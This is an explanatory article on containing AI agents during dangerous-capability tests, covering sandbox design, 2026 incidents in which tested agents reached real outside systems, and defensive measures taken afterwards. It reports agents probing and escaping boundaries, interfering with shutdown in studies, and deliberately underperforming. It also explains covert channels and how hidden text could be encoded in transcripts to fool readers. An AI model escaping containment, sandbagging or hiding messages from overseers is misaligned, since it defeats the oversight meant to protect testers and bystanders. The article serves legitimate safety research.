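# Sandboxed testing of dangerous AI agents: what containment allows and what it hides

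## What a sandbox is and what tests inside one are for

Sandboxed testing means running an AI agent inside an isolated computing environment so that researchers can watch it attempt dangerous things without putting anyone outside at risk. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators test new models this way, often before release. Much of the testing concerns hacking. An agent that can break into computers would be valuable to criminals, and it is also the kind most likely to escape its sandbox. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems belonging to people who had no part in the tests, and testers have been changing their methods since.

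### Agents, transcripts and sandboxes

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by using tools. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, such as a command to run or a page to open, a program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, publishes an open-source testing program called Inspect. Its built-in tools are typical: a command line, Python, text editing, web search and computer control. A run can continue for hours without human input.

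A run's transcript records the model's messages, its tool calls and the results that came back. Most current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. In the transcripts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has analysed, reasoning and tool calls alternate without a human turn between them. The analysts label each stretch of reasoning with the number of the action that follows it, so a reader can compare what the model did with the reasons it gave. Anthropic cautions that models do not always put into words everything that drives them, so the chain of thought may omit a worry that influenced the model or give a reason that was not the one that mattered. Researchers can partly check the stated reasons by resampling, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence in front of it,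 and seeing whether its actions change.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep what an agent does from affecting anything outside it. The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. In the design that UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes, the testing program also runs outside and sends the commands the model requests into the sandbox, where they take effect. UK AISI sorts restrictions into tooling (which tools the agent gets), host (whether it can break into the machine the sandbox runs on) and network (which other systems it can contact). Software engineers have long run untrusted programs this way. Agents are a harder case because, as the institute points out, testers cannot easily predict which tools an agent will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue aims that nobody gave it.

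### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Companies usually release their strongest models with filters that detect and block dangerous requests. In hacking tests these filters are called cyber classifiers, and evaluators often have them disabled. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute does this to find out the most a model can do. If a filter stops an agent halfway through an attack, the test measures the filter rather than the model's full ability. A government needs to know that ability to prepare for someone who gets around the filter.

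A model with its filters disabled may still decline to do something harmful because of its training. But testers can't depend on this for safety, because whether the model declines is part of what they are trying to find out. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns organisations against managing the risk with prompts or built-in safeguards alone. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) goes further, saying that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. With the filters disabled, it is mostly the sandbox that protects outsiders.

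### Capability and propensity

Tests in a sandbox look for an agent's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to choose. A locksmith has the capability to burgle most of the houses on a street, but the neighbours care about the locksmith's propensity to do so.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Voudouris (2026) treats both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On this view, a mathematical capability concerns what a system would do with problems of varying difficulty, and a propensity for harm concerns what it would do if given an incentive to cause harm. A test score is only one manifestation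 of the underlying disposition.

Capability is the easier of the two to establish. If an agent breaks into the target machine, testers know it can, and a few repetitions will show how reliably. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lacked a tool or may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can reduce this doubt by supplying better tools, more time and more attempts.

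No single test run can establish an agent's propensity to misbehave the way one success can establish a capability. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls it "a significantly harder scientific problem" to determine whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity. One difficulty is that misbehavior may be rare. If an agent attacked a bystander in one run out of a thousand, a hundred test runs would have about a 90% chance of showing no attack (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If thousands of people used that agent every day, such attacks would still happen regularly.

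Testers who see no misbehaviour are tempted to adjust the scenario until some appears. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can lead to an unsupported conclusion. Researchers write a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and the model behaves well, so they rework the details until it misbehaves. When they then remove the threat of replacement, the model misbehaves less, and they conclude that it had been protecting itself. This does not follow, because they chose that version for its unusually high count of misbehaviour, and almost any change would probably have lowered the count. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their own adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and on randomly chosen models.

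It can also be unclear which tendency a test has revealed. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models do. It may have less of a drive to preserve itself, or it may be less inclined to meddle with any process that people have set running. Both explanations fit the shutdown test equally well, but they predict different behaviour when the threat to the model does not look like a shutdown. They favour changing one feature of the scenario at a time, such as whether interfering would achieve anything, and comparing how often the model interferes.

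Test designers also have to separate an agent's choices from its abilities. PropensityBench, a set of simulated scenarios from the company Scale AI, gives the agent an acceptable way and a dangerous way to reach its goal. The designers try to make both work equally well, so that an agent's use of the dangerous one tells us something about its choices, since the acceptable one would also have worked.

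### What full containment means

An agent is under full containment when it can affect the outside only through output channels that its operators chose and control. The outside is everything beyond the sandbox, meaning the operators' other computers, the internet, and people, including those who run the test. A network connection that somebody forgot to close breaks full containment because nobody chose it. Unrestricted access to a public website also breaks it, even if the operators chose the website, because they don't control what the agent sends there or what the site does with it.

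Even a fully contained test has to release at least a score or a transcript, or nobody would learn anything from it. A transcript can influence whoever reads it. Operators can also copy software and manuals into the sandbox before the run starts without affecting outsiders. Fetching the same manual from a live website can affect them, because every request also sends a message to the people who operate the site. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* notes that an agent could include sensitive information in such requests.

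So whether containment can be full is partly an engineering question about whether anyone can build a boundary without flaws or oversights. It is also a question about evidence, because testers need to know whether an agent's behaviour still shows what they wanted to learn when it can act only through channels of this kind.

### One task in three set-ups

A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target system. Larger versions take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for such exercises. In a small invented example, the agent has a command line on one of two machines. The second machine holds a file containing the flag, and the designers have planted one weakness through which a skilled attacker could get in. The agent is allowed to attack only the second machine. It soon finds that it lacks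 a program that would make the attack much easier.

In a **sealed** test, the two machines can contact only each other. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the Inspect documentation on isolation, provides for this with an internal network that has no outside connection. A sealed test must also exclude any web search that runs on the model company's servers, because the sandbox's network settings don't control it. The remaining risk of harm comes mainly from a sandbox escape, in which the agent uses a flaw in the boundary to reach what the boundary was meant to block.

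If the agent captures the flag, the testers have strong evidence of capability, because it succeeded without the missing program. If it fails, they cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or only the program. They can see whether it tampers with the exercise or probes the sandbox's boundaries, but not whether it would leave a stranger's computer alone, because the sandbox doesn't contain one. The sparse environment may also influence the agent. UK AISI's article on what sandboxed agents can learn warns that an empty environment can be a sign of a test.

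**Filtered network.** The operators now let the agent reach a short list of outside addresses. *Isolation Levels*, documentation from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, gives the example of the two addresses from which Python users commonly download packages. The agent can download the program it was missing, and the result comes closer to what a real attacker could achieve. How much harm is possible depends on the permitted services, especially on whether they accept uploads as well as provide downloads. A filter that allows only downloads of approved files comes close to full containment, much closer than one that allows any request to a permitted site.

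The list of allowed addresses is a guess, made before anyone knows what the agent will try. In METR's system, when the agent tries an address that isn't on the list, the run shows a failed connection but the operators get no error. A tester who doesn't read the run closely could mistake the missing address for a lack of skill. Testers also learn little about the agent's intentions from the filter. As METR puts it, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." Testers can see how the agent treats the few real services it can reach, but they learn nothing about how it would treat the rest.

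With **open internet access**, the agent can look up documentation, download anything and contact anyone. UK AISI tested agents this way to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker. Open access was standard in the institute's hacking tests until the summer of 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls since then. This is the most informative set-up for measuring capability, because a lack of downloads cannot explain an agent's failure.

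Only a test on the open internet can show whether an agent holds back from attacking real strangers. Suppose the agent cannot find the weakness that the testers planted in the target machine, and considers attacking the people who write a program the machine uses. In a sealed sandbox, it cannot reach them. On the open internet, an agent whose filters the testers have turned off could attack real people who never agreed to take part. Even then, the testers would not learn how often the same model misbehaves in ordinary use, where the filters are on and nobody has asked it to break into anything.

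The conflict is sharper for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. If a capability test needs a program that the sandbox lacks, testers can install it beforehand and keep the sandbox sealed. A propensity test may need an outsider for the agent to attack, and on the open internet testers can observe that attack only by letting it happen. To avoid this, they have to replace the outsider with an imitation, and how the agent interprets the imitation can then affect the result.

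### Evaluation awareness and simulation belief

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. For example, an agent might write, "This is probably a check on whether I stay within the rules." Simulation belief is a model's view that the systems or people it is acting on are not real. An agent with this view might write, "This maintainer is a made-up character, so no one will be hurt." Both quotes are invented. "Belief" here means a view that the model states or acts on, and implies nothing about an inner life.

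An agent can believe that it is being tested without believing that its surroundings are simulated, and vice versa. Someone taking a driving test knows that an examiner is watching, but the roads and pedestrians are real. Someone playing a racing game at home knows that the pedestrians are simulated and that nobody is grading the driving. An agent on a capture-the-flag task is often told in the prompt that this is an exercise, so it knows that somebody is measuring its hacking. It may not know that somebody is also judging its conduct, and it may be wrong about which of the machines it can reach belong to the exercise.

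*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study of an Anthropic model, distinguishes an agent's belief that its victims aren't real from its suspicion that it is being tested, because the two can distort a result in opposite directions. An agent that believes its victims aren't real may do things to them that it would not do to people, and the test then overstates how badly it would behave elsewhere. If it suspects that it is being tested, it may hold back, so the test understates the danger. Both can be present in a single run, and the number of attacks alone does not show which had the larger effect.

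## What must cross the boundary for a test to be useful

An agent needs a task and some software before a run begins, and its testers need a result when the run ends. Information can also leak out in unplanned ways. Computer scientists began to catalogue these leaks in the 1970s, when they worried about untrustworthy software, and people who argue about containing AI still use their categories.

### Lampson's confinement problem

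*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. A tax program that miscalculates leaves the wrong figures as evidence, but one that secretly sends the customer's income to the company that wrote it will generally leave no sign. Lampson looked for rules that would prevent every program from leaking data, but he did not require that every program still work under them.

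Lampson sorted possible leaks by the channel they use. A storage channel is a place where the program can write and another program can later read, such as a temporary file. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to have. Lampson's example is the bill for the service. The program's owner must get a copy, so a dishonest program could encode data in the amount. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

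A covert channel carries information through something that nobody designed for that purpose. For example, a program can vary how hard it makes the computer work, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. The signal may be faint and very slow, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the first program has any effect on the speed that the second one measures.

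Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the program from calling any other program. He found it "quite impractical", because even reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the operating system. His alternative, masking, has the customer rather than the program determine what goes into every legitimate and covert channel. For instance, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system can slow the program down so that its speed reveals nothing. Masking may add a lot of overhead, so Lampson also suggested only limiting how many bits a covert channel can carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that operators could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably.

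Roman Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* applies Lampson's rules to AI. His example of a covert channel is a processor's cooling fan, which a program could speed up and slow down to send Morse code. In Lampson's problem, however, the program's owner is waiting outside for the signal. An agent under test usually has no accomplice, and a signal that nobody reads does no harm. Covert channels become a concern when something outside could read the signal, such as another agent on the same hardware.

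Later runs of the same agent could also pick up what an earlier run left in shared storage. Lampson's rules therefore begin by requiring that a confined program keep no memory between uses. Testers can get much the same effect by starting every run from a fresh copy of the sandbox.

### What goes in and what comes out

Once testers have copied in the task, programs and documents, nothing has to flow inward during the run except the model's own commands. Less obvious things can come in as well, such as the time of day. A slide deck from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI's *The AGI Containment Problem*, warns that access to a clock can reveal a surprising amount, because a program can time how quickly shared hardware responds and infer what other programs are doing. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability.)

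A test may release scores, transcripts and work products, such as a program the agent has repaired. Scores and transcripts affect the outside world mainly through the people who read them, but a work product can also affect it directly once somebody installs it on a real computer. The MIRI slides list past flaws in ordinary software that let a hostile image or piece of text run commands on the computer displaying it, so testers need safe ways to open even a plain transcript.

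The slides also suggest ranking outputs by how much direct control the system has over them, since information is safer to look at when the system has less control over it. The same ranking works for evidence, which is more reliable when the agent has less control over it. An agent can write anything in a closing summary of its work, but it has less control over the log of its commands because the testing program keeps that log. To keep an attack out of the log, the agent would have to refrain from the attack or find a flaw in the logging.

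### A thousand bits or sixteen billion

Suppose testers run a capture-the-flag task 1,000 times in a sealed sandbox and release only one bit per run, which records whether the agent captured the flag. At most 1,000 bits come out, or 125 bytes, about as much as one sentence of plain text.

Now suppose they release full transcripts of a million tokens each, where tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If the model has 100,000 different tokens to choose from, each one can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so the 1,000 transcripts can carry up to 16.6 billion bits, or about two gigabytes. Real text is repetitive and carries far less, but even at an assumed four bits per token, the transcripts contain four million times as much information as the scores.

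The 1,000 bits are enough to answer some questions, but answering others requires the transcripts. If the agent succeeds in 300 of the 1,000 runs, its success rate on this task is probably between 27% and 33%, which is precise enough to compare it with most other agents. If each bit instead records whether the agent touched an off-limits machine, and it never did, the testers can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about 0.3% of runs under the same conditions.

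| Research question | One pass/fail bit per run | Full transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent succeed? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it fail because it lacked a program? | No | Often |
| Did it use the weakness that the designers planted? | No | Usually |
| Did it do something that nobody thought to check for? | No | Often, if someone reads closely |
| Did it suspect a test? | No | Only if its words or actions give this away |

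As a middle option, a program inside the sandbox could answer 20 yes/no questions about each run, which would release 20,000 bits in all. Testers would learn much more than they do from the scores, but only about behaviour they had thought to ask about.

Transcripts also give the agent far more room to affect its readers than scores do. If it can choose between two equally natural wordings once in every hundred tokens, it has 10,000 free choices in a transcript, enough to encode about 200 words of hidden text in prose that looks ordinary. One transcript could then hold ten times as much hidden information as all 1,000 scores together. A misleading explanation in plain English may influence the testers more than any hidden text, since they are reading the transcript for information.

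Everything the researchers learn about the agent depends on what the agent does, so the agent can influence all of it, even a single pass/fail bit. A thousand fresh copies of an agent would struggle to spell out a message with their results, because no copy knows which place in the message is its own. They could all fail on purpose, though, and the testers might then approve a dangerous agent because it looked weak. Restricting the output to one bit prevents complicated messages, but it doesn't make the decision based on that bit any less important, and it deprives the testers of transcripts that might have revealed the deliberate failure.

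### Talking a way out of the box

The older debate about containment assumed a system more intelligent than any person and concentrated on what it might say. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that such a system would persuade somebody to let it out. Some people replied that they could not imagine any words that would make them do it. In 2002 he acted out the situation with two of them. He played the AI, and the other person played the gatekeeper, who could release it. They talked by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game, or $20 in the second, if he failed to get out.

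He won both. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one of these and lost two, for a total of three wins in five games.

This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal". The rules forbid either player to reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. He wanted to stop people from hearing the winning argument and deciding they would have resisted it, but the secrecy also stops anyone from studying what worked. The games were few, one person played the AI in all of them, and the gatekeepers were volunteers. The later gatekeepers seemed to him more curious than convinced, and they also had much more money to lose, so nobody can tell why he did worse against them. Success may also depend heavily on who is playing whom. Another player's account,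 *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, advises against playing with friends, partly because the AI player can tailor arguments to a gatekeeper they know.

The games show that one person can sometimes talk another into opening the box, but they don't provide a rate at which an AI would succeed. They also leave out the outputs that matter most in testing today. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI must win by persuasion, so a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint that the AI could use to escape has not lost. Testers today rarely decide in conversation whether to release an AI, but they do accept files and run code.

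### Systems that only answer questions

If conversation with the AI is the danger, operators can restrict it. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this idea as "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. In a follow-up, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong judged oracles not very safe but "strictly safer than general AIs". An oracle has fewer ways to act, but people ask it questions because they intend to act on the answers.

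Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed restricting the answers much further. The title refers to the philosopher David Chalmers's question of whether people could develop a superhuman AI inside a virtual world from which nothing leaks. Yampolskiy's protocol permits only "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI's help and whose possible answers are equally likely to be right. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first, and the AI replies with a single bit. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years but could not prevent it, because the scientist would then try the other candidate.

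The example also shows how little such a system could contribute. A scientist who tossed a coin would choose correctly half the time, so even a perfect oracle saves only a year and a half on average. It can't propose a third cure nobody had thought of. Critics have doubted that many important questions fit the rules and worried that operators would gradually relax the rules to get more useful answers.

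*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, describes containment as a tool for testing and developing systems that have other, more robust safety properties, not as a long-term solution. MIRI slides with the same title as their 2016 survey of the problem list what a test container should provide. For example, it should have no unexpected channels, keep accurate logs, and reset securely between tests. It should also have reliable tripwires, which are checks that raise an alarm or stop the run if something forbidden happens. The 2017 guidelines also recommend boundaries inside the container so that the system can't disable the tripwires or find out what they are.

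### The argument that containment is impossible to compute

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that mathematics rules out containing a superintelligence. The proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle it, because a program that hasn't stopped yet might still stop later.

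The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly tells us whether running program R on input D would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I. If that ever finishes, it carries out an operation called HarmHumans, which does what its name suggests.
3. T only calculates, in isolation from the world, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
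4. Give HaltHarm to the Harm procedure. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T never stops.
5. The Harm procedure would thus solve the halting problem for every program. Since nothing can do that, there is no such procedure.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs the Harm procedure. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program a computer can run, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no program can contain a superintelligence in this sense.

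### What the proof leaves open

The proof is valid, but it concerns a procedure that must work for every possible program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that the halting result doesn't rule out correct answers for some inputs. Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can contain powerful AI, also notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs.

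A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved for every machine of a particular size, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own illustrations shows. A busy beaver is, roughly, the most productive of the very simple computing machines of a given size that eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues observed that no general procedure can identify busy beavers, and that about 40 machines with five internal states had resisted all attempts to prove that they run forever. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops and checked the proof by computer. The longest run that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

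Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They argue that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but a superintelligence would be a general-purpose program that takes in the state of the whole world. Restricting it enough for a proof would make it useless for the problems people want it to solve. This is a good answer to anyone hoping to prove the agent itself harmless. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can verify arbitrary models, and recommend building the guarantee into a model's architecture from the start, including a guarantee that it always stops.

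A sandbox doesn't depend on either kind of proof, because it blocks effects without having to predict which would be harmful. Under the definition Alfonseca and colleagues use, a box that blocks every action fails to contain the machine, because it also blocks harmless actions. Blocking harmless actions is often acceptable in a test, because the testers want to observe the agent. They can also stop the run after a fixed time, whether or not the program would ever have stopped by itself.

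The proof relies on isolation working, because step 3 treats running T as harmless on the grounds that T has no connection to the world. The proof also needs HarmHumans to be available, which it would not be inside a perfect box. No program there could harm anyone, so "harmless" would be the correct answer for all of them.

Real boxes are imperfect mainly because it is hard to list every channel, rather than because of computability. The boundary can be a much simpler program than the agent, and engineers can try to prove that it blocks the channels on their list. But Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and modern computers are far more complex than his. A graphics card, for example, needs a driver, the software that operates it. The MIRI slides quote a former developer who put one driver at one to two million lines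 of code, plus another million for each programming interface it supports.

The computability result does matter when something useful leaves the sandbox. Suppose a contained agent writes a program that its operators want to run on a real network. No general procedure can let through every harmless program and stop every harmful one. The operators can reject any program they cannot verify as harmless, but they will then lose some harmless and perhaps valuable ones.

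### How much a strict box costs

Some people think containment is easier than this literature makes it sound. *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?* argues that an AI can be dangerous only if it influences the outside world, so strict physical separation from other networks and tight control of local communication should greatly reduce the danger. Other defenders of boxing have suggested removing clocks, network functions and every source of randomness from the program's environment, so that the same inputs always produce the same results. This leaves the program with very little evidence about the machine it runs on. These defenders expect the restrictions to barely slow it down.

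Critics reply that speed is the wrong measure of how much a box limits an AI. If one company's AI can do many jobs that another company's boxed AI can't, the box puts the second company at a disadvantage however fast its AI runs. Designing a better computer chip, for instance, requires detailed knowledge of existing factories and tools, and getting it made means negotiating with suppliers. A box strict enough to exclude all of this leaves little except abstract problems. The system can still learn something from those problems about the people who set them, since their choice and format reflect human technology and habits of thought.

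The objection is strongest against boxing as a permanent way to use AI. Testers can use a much stricter box, because they can throw away everything the agent makes once they have measured it. What they need inside the box depends on what they want to find out. Testing whether an agent can prove a theorem takes little more than the theorem's statement and a proof checker, but testing whether it can break into a company's network requires building or copying an entire network that resembles one.

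## How test environments for agents are sealed today

Testers seal a sandbox with separate controls on the agent's tools, the host machine and the network. Inspect, UK AISI's testing program, is a useful example because its documentation is public and evaluators in several countries rely on it. UK AISI has helped METR, the US government's testing centre CAISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools. According to UK AISI, Apollo replaced its own testing software with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because of Inspect's secure sandboxes.

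### The path of a single command

When an agent issues a command to list the files in a folder, Inspect sends it into the sandbox from outside and returns the output to the model. By default, it returns at most the last 10 megabytes of output.

UK AISI considers this arrangement a security advantage because nothing happens inside the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. In 2025, the institute also expected that future agents might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

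A tool's code runs as part of Inspect, outside the sandbox. Only the work that the tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs inside it. The standard command-line tool sends every command there. But if a tester writes a tool that downloads web pages in its own code, the download happens on the testers' computer and uses its internet connection. UK AISI warns that switching off the sandbox's network has no effect on such a tool.

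Inspect also has a "local" option that runs the agent's commands directly on the testers' machine, without a sandbox. METR blocks this option in Hawk, its system for running Inspect tests, because the commands would have access to the testers' files and credentials.

### Limiting the tools

Restricting an agent's tools is the most direct control. An agent that can't run code, through a command line or otherwise, can't exploit flaws in the machine that only a running program could reach. Testers can restrict tools only so much in a hacking test, though, because the agent needs to run programs to attack anything.

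The most common mistake in sealing a test environment is overlooking tools that run on the model company's own computers, such as web search, code execution and connections to remote services. METR advises testers to treat switching on any of these tools as granting network access, and to leave them off in high-risk tests unless the test is specifically about them.

Hawk's operators can set it to reject a model's requests for such tools. The rejection message names the forbidden tool but doesn't mention the setting that would permit it, since the reader may be the model under test. When testers run several tasks together, the tasks share one credential for contacting the model, so strict isolation on a single task doesn't restrict these tools. Hawk warns testers about this at launch, but they have to notice the warning and move the task to a stricter batch.

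### Separating the sandbox from the host

The host is the physical or virtual machine that runs the sandbox. Its kernel is the core of its operating system, and code that takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in how they keep the agent's programs away from the kernel.

| Type of sandbox | What the agent's programs deal with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's own kernel | Docker, which Inspect supports without extra software |
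| Container with a substitute kernel | A program that does a kernel's job | gVisor, one of the options in Hawk |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel inside a simulated computer | Proxmox, which UK AISI offers for high-risk tests |

A container isolates a set of programs and files from the rest of the machine, but it shares the host's kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel may be enough for an agent to escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to get out it needs a second flaw, in the software that simulates the computer.

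Several mistakes weaken this layer, such as letting the agent write to a folder that the sandbox shares with the host. UK AISI points out that even a single shared folder could let an agent change the settings for later tests. Inspect therefore blocks writable shared folders unless the tester turns on an option with "unsafe" in its name. The block covers only folders, so a tester can still give the agent access to the host by granting the sandbox too many privileges.

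Another mistake is to rely on the agent's lack of administrator rights inside the container, because a capable model may obtain them. Testers can also leave old flaws open by neglecting updates. Inspect checks that the container software has the features it needs, but not that it has the latest security updates.

Stronger separation makes some tests slower or impossible. On METR's most restrictive virtual machines, each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. In one measurement, a script that launched programs one after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 on a less restrictive machine. The difference disappeared when 64 such scripts ran at once. The stronger sandboxes also can't use graphics processors, which many machine-learning tasks need. Tasks granted an exception run in an ordinary container, and METR suggests compensating by blocking internet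 access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval of the agent's actions or using a separate machine.

Testers can also check the boundary by having agents attack it. In March 2026, UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measure whether agents can break out. When scoring such tests, testers can mistake harmless actions for escapes. METR notes that gVisor can look less secure than an ordinary container because some controls that a container locks appear open in gVisor. These controls are imitations, and using them doesn't affect the host. METR therefore tells testers to count an escape only if the agent reached the host.

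### Closing the network

If testers supply no settings of their own, Inspect creates a Docker sandbox with no network connection. A custom settings file replaces the automatic settings completely, and Docker connects sandboxes to the internet by default. A tester who writes a file just to give the agent more memory can therefore also give it internet access by leaving out one line. UK AISI explains this in its documentation. Hacking tests are especially exposed to the mistake because a test with an attacking machine and a target needs a custom file to describe the two machines.

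In the strict setting of Hawk, METR's tool for running tests, the person who launches the tests lists the addresses that the sandbox may reach, and individual tasks can't add to the list. If a task asks for internet access and the list is empty, Hawk refuses to start it. Forgetting an address makes a download fail, which is inconvenient but harmless. The strict setting is optional. The standard setting also starts with no internet access, but a task's own settings can allow it. METR recommends doing one small run to check what the sandbox can reach before a sensitive test.

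Hawk's network controls also stop its sandboxes from contacting other tests or the system that manages them, even when the testers allow access to the public internet. Inspect gives every run its own sandbox and normally deletes it afterwards.

### Containment that doesn't depend on the model

In the summer of 2026, agents under test reached real systems through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's sandbox, through a connection that one of Anthropic's test partners had mistakenly left open, and through internet access that UK AISI had deliberately granted. Stronger virtual machines would not have blocked the open connection or the granted access. Anthropic concluded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

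UK AISI wrote in its August incident report that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". One reason is that testers may run an evaluation thousands of times, so even a rare violation is likely to happen eventually. Violations are also more likely in hacking tests than in ordinary use because, as Anthropic observes, these tests favour agents that persist, probe their surroundings and find ways around obstacles.

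### UK AISI's new rules

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and promised three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, it reported that it had made all three, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and that most testing could start again. It described this as the first phase of a longer effort.

UK AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default, and its staff must now justify any decision to connect one. The institute already controlled network access in detail in evaluations other than its cyber ranges. Staff are now building finer controls into the cyber ranges too, which they hope will keep the tests realistic.

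A second change is live monitoring designed for the tests, which can flag or block an action outside the agent's task. In July, the institute discovered the problem when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had begun acting on outsiders three days earlier.

The institute has also added checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push agents towards forbidden methods. Checking the tasks should reduce the problem but probably won't eliminate it, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

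### Anthropic's blocking monitor and audit

Anthropic paused its outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It then built an automated classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action takes effect, ends the run and alerts a person. Before this, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs ended. A later review may find the same action, but too late to prevent effects such as a message reaching a stranger.

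A blocking monitor can miss a dangerous action or raise a false alarm. A missed action goes ahead unless another layer stops it. A false alarm ends a run that might have succeeded, which makes the agent look less capable than it is. False alarms are a particular problem in hacking tests, where the agent's job is to attack the target machine. Anthropic therefore tells its partners to give their monitors the same description of the limits that the agent receives, including which machines belong to the exercise.

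Anthropic has added a similar classifier to some of its training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Training reinforces rewarded behaviour, so a model that sometimes evaded the classifier and completed its task could learn to do so more often.

Anthropic also used automated monitors to audit transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the tests that ran inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources that were off limits. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

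The audit's results are reassuring about the strength of Anthropic's sandboxes, but less so about how carefully people had set them up. The audit covered only internal tests, whereas the incidents Anthropic reported in July took place in a partner's environment. An automated review can also miss problems. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation, and it is having unreleased models attack its virtual machines so it can fix the weaknesses they find.

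In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders but makes the tests somewhat less realistic.

### Conditions for outside testers

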